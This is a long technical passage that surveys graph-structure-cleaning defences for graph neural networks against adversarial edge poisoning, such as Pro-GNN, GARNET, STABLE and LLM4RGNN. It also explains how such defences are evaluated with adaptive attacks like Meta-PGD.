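| Graph first, then classifier | 73.7% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Both together | 82.3% | 76.4% | 69.7% |

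With 5% of edges changed, learning the graph first and then the classifier was worse than having no defence, and joint learning was 8.6 points better than this two-stage version. With 25% changed, the two-stage version was slightly better. Jin, Ma and colleagues concluded that joint learning helps to defend against attacks, but in these results it helped mainly when few edges had been changed.

This fits how the classification loss behaved in the other tests. When few edges are false, the low-rank and smoothness terms probably remove many useful edges, and the classifier's gradient can restore some of them. When the graph is heavily poisoned, there is less to restore. Oddly, the two-stage version did better with 15% of edges changed than with 5%, perhaps because its settings suited heavy attacks and removed too much from a mildly attacked graph.

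### Memory and computing time

A GCN needs to store only the edges that exist, and Pubmed has 44,338 of them. Pro-GNN stores a weight for every pair of nodes, because the low-rank step can put weight anywhere. With 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, the matrix for Pubmed's 19,717 nodes needs

$$19{,}717^2\times4\ \text{bytes}\approx1.6\ \text{GB}.$$

The gradient, the momentum and the two factors $U$ and $V$ of a full decomposition are all matrices of the same size as $S$, so training needs several times more memory than $S$ alone. The large citation graph in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark has 169,343 nodes, so $S$ alone would take about 115 GB. The graphics cards in their experiments had 44 GB each.

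Time is an even tighter limit, because every update of the graph requires a new singular value decomposition. The time a full decomposition takes grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Pubmed has about eight times as many nodes as Cora, so one decomposition takes roughly 500 times as long.

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested Pro-GNN only on two small graphs, Cora-ML and Citeseer, but training it still took a great deal of computation because of the nuclear norm. They estimate that most of their experiments take a few hours to reproduce, but those with Pro-GNN and another defence, GRAND, would probably take several days of GPU time. To make their attacks practical, they dropped the nuclear norm when training the extra copies of Pro-GNN that the attacks required, and found that this did not weaken the attacks. According to the notes that accompany Pro-GNN's code, reproduced in Gitpedia's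 *Pro-GNN*, the original paper gave no results on large graphs, and others are encouraged to try them.

### When the graph changes after training

Jin, Ma and colleagues limited their claims to poisoning, where the attacker changes the graph before Pro-GNN learns a replacement. Jin, Li and colleagues likewise describe methods that clean the graph as mainly a defence against poisoning. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after Pro-GNN has learned its replacement. For example, if a platform trains Pro-GNN in January and an attacker adds edges in February, it is unclear what Pro-GNN should do with the new edges.

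The platform could keep using the January matrix $S$. The attack would then have no effect, since the classifier would never receive the new edges. But the classifier would also ignore every genuine edge from February, and it could not use the edges of a new user, who has no row in $S$. This is only an option if the graph hardly changes.

Another possibility is to run the trained GCN directly on the February graph. The GCN would then use the false edges at full weight, so the learned graph would offer no protection. Any remaining robustness would have to come from the GCN's weights, which Pro-GNN trained on a cleaner graph.

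The platform could also learn a new $S$ from the February graph while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. This would filter the new edges, but the platform would have to repeat the most computationally intensive part of the method whenever the graph changed. If it retrained the classifier as well, the attack would be poisoning rather than evasion.

Mujkanovic and colleagues later evaluated Pro-GNN under both poisoning and evasion, and even listed it among the defences whose original papers had covered both. But they do not specify which graph the trained model reads after an evasion attack. The model cannot have read only the old $S$, because their evasion attacks would then have had no effect. If it read the altered graph directly, their evasion results for Pro-GNN measure the robustness of its trained weights, not of the learned graph.

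The standard software doesn't settle the question either. The sample code in DeepRobust's *Introduction to Graph Defense with Examples* trains GCN-Jaccard and RGCN on a graph that Metattack has already changed, then tests them by passing in only a list of test nodes. It supplies no second graph, so anyone who follows the example is testing defense against poisoning.

Ngo and colleagues clearly separate evasion from poisoning in their 2026 benchmark, but they did not include Pro-GNN among their defences.

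## What other ways are there to clean or relearn the graph?

Pro-GNN evaluates an edge using the features at its two ends, the labels near it and how well it fits the rest of the graph, and it relearns the graph while training the classifier. Most other defences in this family use less or different evidence and clean the graph before training. The simplest make a single pass over the edges.

### Deleting edges between papers with few words in common

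GCN-Jaccard, which Wu and colleagues published in 2019, is a filter followed by an ordinary GCN. For every edge it computes the Jaccard similarity

$$J_{ij}=\frac{|W_i\cap W_j|}{|W_i\cup W_j|},$$

where $W_i$ is the set of vocabulary words in paper $i$, and it deletes the edge if $J_{ij}$ is below a threshold. If two papers have 18 vocabulary words each and share four of them, the similarity is $4/32\approx0.13$. If they share only one, it is $1/35\approx0.03$. A threshold of 0.05 would keep the first edge and delete the second.

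The filter needs no training and no matrix of all pairs, but it also deletes genuine citations between papers with few words in common. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Representations Make A Stronger Defender*, counted the edges that a Jaccard filter deleted from Cora after Metattack had changed 20% of them. Of the 1,705 deleted edges, 691 were the attacker's and 1,014 were genuine. The filter removed at least two-thirds of the false edges, but also about a fifth of the real citations. Losing 259 of those citations did little harm, because they joined papers from different classes.

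Whether this is a good trade depends on how severe the attack is. In the same experiments, GCN-Jaccard scored 81.8% on clean Cora, while the plain GCN scored 83.6%. With 5% of edges changed, GCN-Jaccard led 80.2% to 76.4%, and with 20% changed, it led 73.1% to 60.3%.

### Keeping only the strongest patterns

GCN-SVD, by Entezari and colleagues (2020), ignores the features and looks only at the adjacency matrix. It keeps the $r$ largest singular values at full strength and drops the rest:

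$$A_r=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top.$$

Pro-GNN instead subtracts the same amount from every singular value, step by step. To compare the two, take the earlier graph of two groups of three papers with one false edge between them, whose singular values were 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59. Keeping the largest two gives these weights:

| Pair of papers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The false edge | 1 | 0.56 |
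| Genuine edges that touch the false edge | 1 | 1.00 |
| Other genuine edges | 1 | 0.97 |
| A paper on the false edge and the other group's remaining papers | 0 | 0.21 |
| Papers in different groups, neither on the false edge | 0 | $-0.11$ |

The weights of the genuine edges barely change, whereas Pro-GNN's shrinkage lowered them to between 0.80 and 0.86. However, every pair of papers now has a weight, and some weights are negative.

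This toy graph suits GCN-SVD because two patterns describe it. Real graphs contain many more. The clean Cora graph has a rank of 2,192, but defenders typically keep only around 50 singular values to save computing time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *GARNET* that GCN-SVD lowered accuracy on clean Cora from 81.4% to 73.9%, but raised it from 56.3% to 62.4% after a 20% Metattack. Keeping more singular values improved accuracy on the clean graph, but keeping nearly all of them includes the small ones, where most of Metattack's effects appear.

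### GARNET: a sparse graph from the same patterns

GARNET tackles two problems that Pro-GNN and GCN-SVD share. Both need a dense matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes, and both can destroy genuine structure by pushing the rank too low. GARNET also starts from the strongest patterns in the attacked graph, but uses them as coordinates for the nodes and then draws a new, sparse graph:

1. **Coordinates.** It takes the $r$ smallest eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the normalised Laplacian and their eigenvectors $v_k$, and multiplies each eigenvector by $\sqrt{|1-\lambda_k|}$. The $i$-th entries of the results are the coordinates $V_i$ of node $i$.
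2. **Candidate edges.** It joins each node to its $k$ nearest nodes in these coordinates, with $k$ around 50.
3. **Pruning.** It computes a second set of coordinates $U_i$ from the candidate graph and deletes every candidate edge for which
$$s_{ij}=\frac{\|U_i-U_j\|^2}{\|V_i-V_j\|^2}$$
is below a threshold.
4. **Training.** It trains any GNN on what is left.

If the leading eigenvalues of the normalised adjacency matrix are non-negative, the product $V_i\cdot V_j$ equals entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix's rank-$r$ approximation. The coordinates therefore hold the same information as this dense approximation in far less space. For Pubmed with $r=50$, storing them takes about one million numbers instead of 389 million.

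The second step relies on linked nodes being close together. If each node's coordinates are first divided by $\sqrt{d_i}$, the squared distances over all edges add up to $\sum_k\lambda_k(1-\lambda_k)$ when no $\lambda_k$ exceeds 1, which is at most $r/4$. Deng and colleagues state this bound without the division, and without it the bound can fail. On a star with nine leaves and $r=1$, the sum is 2, while the bound is 0.25. It is therefore reasonable to expect genuine neighbours to be among the candidates, but this is not guaranteed, particularly where a hub is linked to nodes with few edges.

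The ratio in the third step comes from a statistical model in which the graph determines how the coordinates vary together. A high ratio means two nodes are close in the original coordinates but far apart in the candidate graph, so the edge between them adds something the other edges do not.

GARNET does not directly use the original edges in its final graph. It relies on the assumption that false edges barely affect the leading patterns. This is plausible for a graph as a whole but less plausible for a paper with one genuine citation and three false ones.

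GARNET scales well to large graphs. Deng and colleagues ran it in four hours on ogbn-products, a graph of 2.4 million products. They also attacked ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, with GR-BCD, which Geisler and colleagues had built for large graphs. With an attack budget of 25% of the edges, accuracy was 45.2% for a GCN, 47.5% for GNNGuard, 45.3% for the Soft Median with diffusion and 61.3% for GARNET. On the clean graph, GARNET lowered accuracy by less than a point.

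The nearest-neighbour step has no useful gradient, so Deng and colleagues could not easily attack GARNET directly. They instead used LowBlow, an attack by Entezari and colleagues on the large singular values. GARNET reached 77.7% on Cora, against 74.8% with no cleaning and 26.0% with GCN-SVD's cleaning. LowBlow was not designed for GARNET, so this is a weaker test than attacking GARNET's own steps.

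### STABLE: representations learned without labels

Another weakness of Pro-GNN is that its classifier trains on a poisoned graph and then helps decide which edges to keep. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that such a classifier is least reliable when the attack is large, because the attacker meant to make it fail. They proposed STABLE, which compares nodes using representations learned without labels.

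Leaving out the labels isn't enough on its own. *Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense Against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* points out that learning from an attacked graph makes the two ends of a false edge look more alike. For example, suppose a paper and its two neighbours have the value $+1$, and another paper and its two neighbours have $-1$. If an attacker joins the two papers, one round of averaging moves them to $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, which halves the difference that a filter would use to detect the false edge.

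STABLE therefore cleans the graph roughly before it learns anything:

1. It deletes edges with low feature similarity, as GCN-Jaccard does.
2. It makes $M$ copies of the cleaned graph and restores a small random share of the deleted edges in each. Since many of those edges are false, each copy resembles a lightly attacked graph.
3. It trains a one-layer GCN so that a node's representation in the cleaned graph matches a summary of every copy.
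4. It deletes edges whose ends have dissimilar representations, and adds edges from each node to the $k$ nodes most similar to it.

The loss in the third step is

$$-\frac1{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\log\mathcal D(h_i,s_j)+\log\big(1-\mathcal D(\tilde h_i,s_j)\big)\Big].$$

Here $h_i$ is the representation of node $i$, and the summary $s_j$ is based on the average representation in copy $j$. The vector $\tilde h_i$ is the representation node $i$ would get if the features were shuffled among the nodes. The function $\mathcal D$, which STABLE trains at the same time, estimates the probability that a representation and a summary belong together. A node's representation has to match every copy, whichever edges that copy restored, so it should not depend much on a few suspicious edges.

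For a fair comparison on Cora with 20% of edges changed, Li, Liu and colleagues set the thresholds so that each filter removed about a thousand edges:

| Filter | False edges removed | Genuine edges removed | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 447 | 561 | 44% |
| GNNGuard | 482 | 600 | 45% |
| STABLE | 601 | 434 | 58% |

The learned representations are clearly better than raw word overlap, but more than four in ten of the edges STABLE removed were genuine. The edges STABLE adds can make up for some of this loss, and they improved accuracy at every $k$ tested.

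STABLE also changes the classifier. Metattack tends to join nodes with few edges, and the GCN gives such neighbours extra weight. STABLE replaces the GCN's factor $(d_id_j)^{-1/2}$ with $(d_id_j)^{\alpha}$, then normalises, and gives more weight to the node itself. Suppose a node has a genuine neighbour with nine edges and a false one with two. Ignoring self-connections, a GCN gives the false neighbour about twice the weight of the genuine one. With $\alpha=0.6$, STABLE gives the genuine neighbour about 2.5 times the weight of the false one.

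With 20% of edges changed, STABLE reached 77.8% accuracy on Cora and 72.8% on Citeseer, while Pro-GNN reached 64.4% and 55.5%. But STABLE's best settings depend on the size of the attack. On the clean graph, the best values were $k=1$ and $\alpha=-0.5$ (the GCN's weighting). With 20% of edges changed, they were $k=7$ and $\alpha=0.6$. A real defender doesn't know how many edges are false and would have to find these values by testing on labelled nodes in the poisoned graph.

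### Learning from the part of the graph that looks clean

All the filters that compare words assume that the attacker has not changed the features. *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (Yoon and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its method, SG-GSR, looks for a small, trustworthy part of the attacked graph and learns from it what a genuine edge looks like.

SG-GSR looks for a clean part of the graph by ranking the edges twice, once by feature similarity and once by structural proximity. It measures proximity with node2vec, which gives similar vectors to nodes that random walks tend to visit together. It keeps only edges near the top of both lists. On the attacked Cora graph, when it kept 40% of all the edges, about 95% of those were genuine.

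Throwing away 60% of the edges creates two new problems. One is that the remaining graph is too thin to learn from. SG-GSR therefore adds edges between similar nodes for which the classifier predicts similar classes. It compares two lists of predicted probabilities $P_i$ and $P_j$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\mathrm{JSD}_{ij}=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P_i\|M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P_j\|M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P_i+P_j).$$

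With two classes, the divergence between the predictions $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.8,0.2)$ is 0.01, while between $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.1,0.9)$ it is 0.37. SG-GSR adds edges between the pairs of nodes with the lowest divergence. Adding random edges instead gave worse results than adding none.

The other problem is that most of the surviving edges belong to well-connected nodes, so the method would learn little about the nodes that are easiest to attack. SG-GSR groups the edges by whether they join two well-connected nodes, two poorly connected nodes, or one of each. It computes a separate loss for each group, so the well-connected nodes no longer dominate training.

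SG-GSR then uses what it has learned to give every edge of the attacked graph an attention weight. A softmax sets the weights across each node's neighbours, so a false edge can get a very small weight but never exactly zero.

With 25% of Cora's edges changed by Metattack, SG-GSR scored 83.1%, STABLE 79.0% and Pro-GNN 70.7%. When In and colleagues also added random noise to the features, SG-GSR fell to 67.6% and Pro-GNN to 47.7%, which is worse than the 56.5% of SuperGAT, the undefended attention network on which SG-GSR is built. SG-GSR was still the best method in that test on Cora, but its 15-point drop suggests that it depends a good deal on the features.

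### Training a detector on attacks

Researchers picked word overlap and low rank by hand, and an attacker can choose edges that fit them. In *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead have a network learn how false edges differ from real ones. Their defence, GOOD-AT, treats false edges as out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different source than the model's usual examples.

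GOOD-AT starts from a clean graph, trains a GCN on it and attacks it with PGD. The attacker's edges serve as examples of false edges and the original ones as examples of genuine edges. For the edge between $u$ and $v$, the detector gets

$$e_{uv}=\big[\,f(\hat A,X)_u,\ f(\hat A,X)_v,\ x_u,\ x_v\,\big],$$

where $f$ is the GCN and $\hat A$ is the attacked graph. The detector is a small two-layer network. PGD picks its final edges at random, so each run gives a different attack, and GOOD-AT trains up to 20 detectors on different runs. When a new graph arrives, it deletes every edge that at least one detector flags.

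That rule could delete many genuine edges. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flagged 1% of them and the errors were independent, the defence would delete 18%. But going from 5 detectors to 20 raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.3% on clean Cora, and from 73.4% to 76.8% when PGD changed 15% of the edges, so the detectors probably make few mistakes, or mostly make the same ones.

Unlike Pro-GNN, this design can check edges added after training without relearning the graph. If an attacker adds edges in February, the defender can check them with the detectors from January. However, the defender needs a January graph that nobody has attacked yet.

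Li, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the detectors had only learned to recognise PGD, using eight sets of attacks, each designed against a different model. Their score measures how far accuracy stays above that of a words-only classifier as the attacker changes up to 15% of the edges. A score of 0 means doing no better than that classifier. On Cora, a GCN would score 0.61 if no attack had any effect. GOOD-AT scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on all eight sets, and the plain GCN between 0.32 and 0.58.

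*GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same detectors when adapting a large pretrained GNN to a new graph without changing its weights. It keeps the edges they flag and adds a learned vector to the features of the nodes at both ends. It does something similar for nodes with few edges or unusually dissimilar neighbours. A false alarm does less harm than it would if flagged edges were deleted, because the genuine edge stays in the graph.

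### Asking a language model

A word list records that two papers both contain "network" but not whether one is about neurons and the other about routers. When the nodes have full texts, a language model can read the texts at both ends of a link and judge whether the link makes sense. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a defence called LLM4RGNN on this idea in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*

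They estimated that asking GPT-4 about every pair of nodes in Pubmed would cost $9.72 million, so they used it to train a smaller model. They attacked a separate citation graph with three algorithms, then asked GPT-4 to rate the relevance of linked papers from 1 to 6 and explain each rating. They kept only the answers that agreed with the known status of the edge. They then used the resulting data, from 26,518 edges, to fine-tune Mistral-7B, an open model that can run on the defender's own hardware.

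To clean a new graph, the fine-tuned model rates every existing edge, and the defender deletes those with low ratings. A second, much faster network learns from these ratings and predicts missing edges to add. On Cora with 20% of edges changed, Mistral-7B left 102 of the attacker's 1,053 edges in place and GPT-4 itself left 90. A GCN on the cleaned graph reached 78.7% accuracy, and adding the predicted edges raised this to 81.4%. In the same experiment, STABLE reached 78.7% and Pro-GNN 76.1%.

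These numbers understate how much the added edges matter. On Pubmed, the language model caught only 57% of the false edges, perhaps because all the papers are about diabetes, so any two look fairly relevant to each other. Yet accuracy was 85.0%, barely below the 86.2% on the clean graph. LLM4RGNN had added 97,057 edges to a graph that originally had 44,338. On a smaller version of ogbn-arxiv, accuracy was even higher after the attack (69.2%) than before it (68.2%). With this many added edges, the method is mostly building a new graph from the texts, but the main comparisons don't include a classifier that uses the same texts without the graph.

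The language model may also have memorized some of the answers. The papers in these benchmarks are public and older than the models, so GPT-4 and Mistral-7B may have been trained on their reference lists. They wouldn't have this advantage on a company's private transaction records. However, replacing 10% to 40% of the text at random changed accuracy by less than two points, so the method doesn't seem to need an exact match.

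The language-model approach can't yet handle graphs without text, and running time is still a concern even with a small model. Mistral-7B took about 0.7 seconds per edge and seven hours for the complete ogbn-arxiv graph.

### Filters for graphs where neighbours differ

Jaccard, STABLE and the language model all treat a link between dissimilar nodes as suspicious. In *GJDNet*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on heterophilous graphs tended to add edges between *similar* nodes, so a similarity filter would delete the genuine edges and keep the false ones.

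GJDNet projects the features into several smaller spaces and compares neighbours separately in each, since two nodes may be linked for one reason and differ in every other respect. It then measures how skewed the similarities are within each neighbourhood and filters out neighbours whose similarity is unusually high or low, rather than applying a fixed rule about which similarities are good. This should work as long as false neighbours are a minority, which a median also requires.

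*AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) turns the problem around. During training, one network proposes edge changes with probabilities $P_{ij}$, and the classifier has to work on the altered graph

$$A'_{ij}=A_{ij}(1-P_{ij})+(1-A_{ij})P_{ij}.$$

Another network penalises changes that make the graph look unrealistic. The idea is closer to adversarial training than to cleaning, because the aim is a classifier that tolerates bad edges.

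### Does learning the graph help at all?

Nearly all of these papers report large gains over a GCN, but not all of the gains come from the graph. *Rethinking Structure Learning For Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes STABLE as building representations and then filtering edges in a refinement step. STABLE's gains also depend heavily on its classifier.

Li and colleagues tested STABLE on Cora with 20% of the edges changed. Changing only the weights in the GCN, without removing any edges, raised accuracy from 60.3% to 69.6%. The complete method reached 77.8%, so the new weights alone accounted for about half of the improvement.

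Deng and colleagues' results point the same way. They combined several cleaning methods with two classifiers, a GCN and GPRGNN, a network that learns how much weight to give to information from each distance. Nobody designed GPRGNN as a defence. These are the accuracies on Cora before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges:

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GPRGNN, clean | GPRGNN, attacked |
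|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | 81.4% | 56.3% | 83.1% | 74.3% |
| GCN-SVD | 73.9% | 62.4% | 81.6% | 78.5% |
| Pro-GNN | 78.6% | 72.3% | 82.0% | 76.3% |
| GARNET | 79.6% | 73.9% | 82.7% | 81.3% |

GPRGNN on the uncleaned graph beat a GCN combined with any of the cleaning methods. Pro-GNN's gain shrank from 16 points with the GCN to 2 with GPRGNN, where GCN-SVD, which cleans the graph only once, overtook it. GARNET still added 7 points to GPRGNN, so cleaning can help a good classifier, but testing it only with a plain GCN makes cleaning look much more valuable than it is.

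Cleaning a graph that has not been attacked has little benefit. In the table, every cleaning method lowered accuracy on clean graphs with both classifiers. Elsewhere, Pro-GNN's accuracy on clean Cora ranges from one point above a GCN's in tests by Li, Liu and colleagues to about three points below in those by Zhang and colleagues. On heterophilous graphs, Pro-GNN can reduce accuracy sharply. Deng and colleagues found that GPRGNN scored 61.4% on one version of clean Chameleon, but only 48.4% on the graph that Pro-GNN learned. Even after an attack, GPRGNN scored higher on the uncleaned graph, with 53.2% compared to 46.7%.

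The benefit also seems to depend on the attack being artificial. In and colleagues built two graphs of Amazon products, with edges between products that the same person had reviewed, and simulated fraudsters who post fake reviews. SG-GSR beat the undefended SuperGAT by only 1.5 points on the first graph and 1.3 on the second, compared with 20 points on Cora under Metattack. STABLE was slightly worse than SuperGAT on the first graph. This is only one simulation, but it is closer than Metattack to what a shop would face.

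The strongest evidence for learning the graph comes from Polblogs, where the nodes have no word features to compensate for damaged edges. With 20% of the edges changed, the GCN scored 68.5%, Pro-GNN 73.7% and STABLE 88.5%. Some of STABLE's lead may again come from its different weights, but the undamaged part of the graph evidently contains enough information to repair much of the rest.

The case for learning the graph jointly with the classifier is weaker. GARNET, STABLE and LLM4RGNN all finish the graph before training the classifier, and all three beat Pro-GNN in their own papers' tests. This suggests that a defender can do without joint training, though it doesn't prove that joint training is a mistake, because these methods differ from Pro-GNN in many other ways. A poisoning defence by Li, Chen and colleagues doesn't learn a graph at all. It cuts every edge between training and test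 nodes, uses a words-only classifier to label some of the test nodes, and trains on those. On the score described above, it got at least 0.45 under each of the eight sets of attacks. Pro-GNN got between 0.12 and 0.29 on seven of them, and the plain GCN between 0.11 and 0.20. The defence works because these attacks put nearly all their false edges around the training nodes. An attacker could spread them out, but Li, Chen and colleagues found that this made the attack much weaker.

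As with RGCN, each method's scores vary so much between research groups that small differences between the cleaning methods probably mean little. With 20% of Cora's edges changed by Metattack, Pro-GNN scored 64.4% in Li, Liu and colleagues' tests, 72.3% in Deng and colleagues' and 76.1% in Zhang and colleagues'. STABLE scored 87.2% on Pubmed in its own paper and 72.5% in Zhang and colleagues' rerun at the same attack rate. The groups used different data splits, features and settings, and each had more reason to tune its own method than its rivals'.

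## How is a defence tested against an attacker who knows it?

Most of the attack results so far come from transfer attacks with a plain GCN as the surrogate. These results only measure how well a defence withstands edge changes chosen to harm a GCN, and an attacker who knows the defence would choose different ones.

Suppose the defence is GCN-Jaccard, which here deletes edges with a word similarity below 0.05, and the attacker can add two of these four edges:

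| Candidate edge | Harm to a plain GCN | Word similarity | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.00 | deleted |
| B | 0.9 | 0.02 | deleted |
| C | 0.7 | 0.06 | kept |
| D | 0.6 | 0.08 | kept |

A transfer attack picks A and B, and the filter deletes both, so the defence looks perfect. An attacker who knows about the filter picks C and D instead and does 1.3 units of harm. Without any defence the harm would be 1.9 units, so the filter prevents only about a third of it.

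An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because there may be worse changes it didn't find. But a stronger attack brings that limit closer to the defence's true robustness.

Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that transfer tests are especially misleading for filters designed around the edges changed by a single attack, often Nettack. Such a filter does well against similar attacks almost by construction.

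### What image classification had already taught

Some defences for image classifiers have failed against attackers who knew how they worked. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that were said to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients: they kept useful gradients from the attacker without making the classifier much harder to fool. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

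One of the defences replaced each pixel's brightness with a string of zeros and ones, a step with no useful gradient. The designers' own attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%. Athalye and colleagues kept this step when running the classifier but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%. For defences that use randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

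One sign that an attack is failing for technical reasons is that attackers without access to the model do better than attackers with full access. Another is that random search finds harmful changes that a gradient attack missed.

Two years later, nearly all new image defences came with adaptive tests, but these were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences using only well-known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

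### Seven defences, chosen in advance

Mujkanovic and colleagues brought this approach to graphs. They picked seven of the 49 published defences in their survey to attack, favouring highly cited ones with public code. They chose the seven before running any experiments and reported the results for all of them, so they could not have picked only the defences that turned out to be weak.

| What the defence improves | Defences tested |
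|---|---|
| The graph, before training | GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD |
| The graph, during training | Pro-GNN |
| The training | GRAND |
| The architecture, with a rule for edge weights | GNNGuard |
| The architecture, with a probabilistic model | RGCN |
| The architecture, with robust aggregation | Soft Median with diffusion |

GRAND is the only one of these defences that isn't based on a GCN. It blanks out the features of random nodes, averages the remaining features over neighbourhoods of several sizes, and trains an ordinary neural network to give similar predictions whichever nodes were blanked out.

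They left out adversarial training, partly because it needs a clean graph. If the graph is poisoned, the defender would train the model to give stable predictions around the wrong graph, which might even reinforce the attack. An adaptive poisoning attack would also take a great deal of computation, since each training run itself includes many attacks.

The experiments used Citeseer and a graph labelled Cora-ML, although it has the same 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges as the largest component of Cora. Each graph was split five times into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. Every defence was tested against local and global attacks, each as both evasion and poisoning, even if its designers had considered only one of these four settings.

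The local attacks used 120 targets per split, 20 from each of six degree ranges between 1 and 25. The attacker could change up to twice as many edges as the target had neighbours. In global attacks, the attacker could change up to 15% of all edges.

Many of the defences did badly with their original settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned them to be more robust to adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy. They did the same for the plain GCN, which ended up with 64 hidden units instead of 16 and no dropout (the random removal of units during training). If they had tuned only the defences, some of the defences' apparent advantage over the GCN would have come from the tuning.

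The comparison probably still favours the defences slightly. Many researchers have spent years improving attacks on the GCN, so its measured robustness is likely to be close to its true robustness. The attacks on the seven defences were new, and stronger ones may exist.

### Getting useful gradients

An attack like PGD requires gradients that measure how the attacker's loss would change if the weight of any edge, present or absent, changed slightly. An attacker can compute these gradients directly for a plain GCN or RGCN, but some of the other defences block them.

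GNNGuard removes edges between nodes whose similarity is below 0.1. In a direct calculation, such an edge has no gradient, so the attacker can't tell whether it would be useful in combination with other changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues rearranged the calculation to keep the gradient. The Soft Median measures distances only to a node's existing neighbours, so edges the attacker might add have no gradient either. To give those edges gradients, they measured distances to every node during the attack.

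GCN-SVD needed a more elaborate solution. The gradient of a singular value decomposition is very unstable, so they avoided computing it. If $A_r$ is the filtered version of the clean graph and $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, they approximated the filtered version of the attacked graph as

$$A_r+\delta A\odot W,\qquad W_{ij}=\frac{Q_{ii}+Q_{jj}}{2},\qquad Q=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_kv_k^\top,$$

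where $v_1,\dots,v_r$ are the singular vectors that the defence keeps. The weight $W_{ij}$ estimates how much of a new edge between $i$ and $j$ would survive the filter.

The approximation steers the attack towards hubs, where the filter removes little. For example, suppose two hubs are each linked to nine nodes that have no other links, and the filter keeps the four largest singular values. Then $Q_{ii}$ is 1 for each hub and $1/9$ for each outer node. A new edge between the hubs has weight 1, while one between two outer nodes has weight 0.11.

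Mujkanovic and colleagues used the approximation only to find which edges to change. To measure the damage, they always ran the unmodified defence on the changed graph.

Some defences take less work to attack. For GCN-Jaccard, it was enough to restrict Nettack to edges that the filter would keep. A first working attack took about half an hour, compared with three days for GCN-SVD.

Most local attacks also didn't need gradients. The study's greedy brute-force attack tries every possible edge change at the target and its direct neighbours, runs the defended model each time, and keeps the most harmful change. It repeats this search until the target is misclassified or the budget runs out. For a target with four neighbours in Cora, each round takes about 12,400 trials. The attack adapts to any defence automatically because it uses only the defence's outputs, and it was often the strongest local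 attack tested.

### A loss that doesn't waste the budget

Attackers often maximise the cross-entropy, the loss that the defender minimises in training. In a global attack, this can waste edge changes on nodes that are already misclassified, because their cross-entropy keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

Let a node's margin $m$ be the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class, so that a negative margin means an error. With two classes, the cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues proposed using $-\tanh(m)$ instead, which levels off once a node is clearly lost. Suppose the attacker has one edge left and can use it in one of two ways:

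| Use of the edge | Margin before | Margin after | Gain in cross-entropy | Gain in tanh loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a node already misclassified | $-2$ | $-5$ | 2.88 | 0.04 |
| On a node still classified correctly | $0.3$ | $-0.2$ | 0.24 | 0.49 |

An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy would choose the first use, although only the second causes a new error. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because a higher value doesn't always mean a more successful attack. The margin alone is enough for local attacks, because there are no other nodes to waste the budget on.

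### Following the gradient through training

For a poisoning attack, one option is to compute an evasion attack and train the defence on the resulting graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that this was usually weaker than differentiating through the training itself, as Metattack does. They combined that idea with PGD in an attack called Meta-PGD, which repeats the update

$$\delta A\leftarrow\Pi_\Delta\Big(\delta A+\alpha\,\nabla_{\delta A}\,\ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta(\delta A)}(A+\delta A,X),\,y\big)\Big).$$

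Here $\theta(\delta A)$ is the weights learned by training on the changed graph, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\Delta$ brings the changes back within the budget. Meta-PGD can reverse an earlier change, which Metattack never does.

Attacking Pro-GNN required additional techniques. Edge changes from an evasion attack harmed a retrained Pro-GNN only if it was trained with the same random seed as the attacker's copy. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore trained several copies with different seeds and picked one at random for each step of the attack. Meta-PGD also tended to get stuck, so they started it from the edge changes found by a strong attack on a GCN.

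### One score for all budgets

Different attacks may work best at different budgets. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore recorded the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget, including attacks that used fewer edges and attacks that they had designed for other defences. Here is an invented example in which a words-only classifier scores 60%:

| Edges changed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
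|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack from a GCN | 80% | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| First adaptive attack | 80% | 74% | 60% | 55% |
| Second adaptive attack | 80% | 70% | 64% | 52% |
| Lowest accuracy | 80% | 70% | 60% | 52% |

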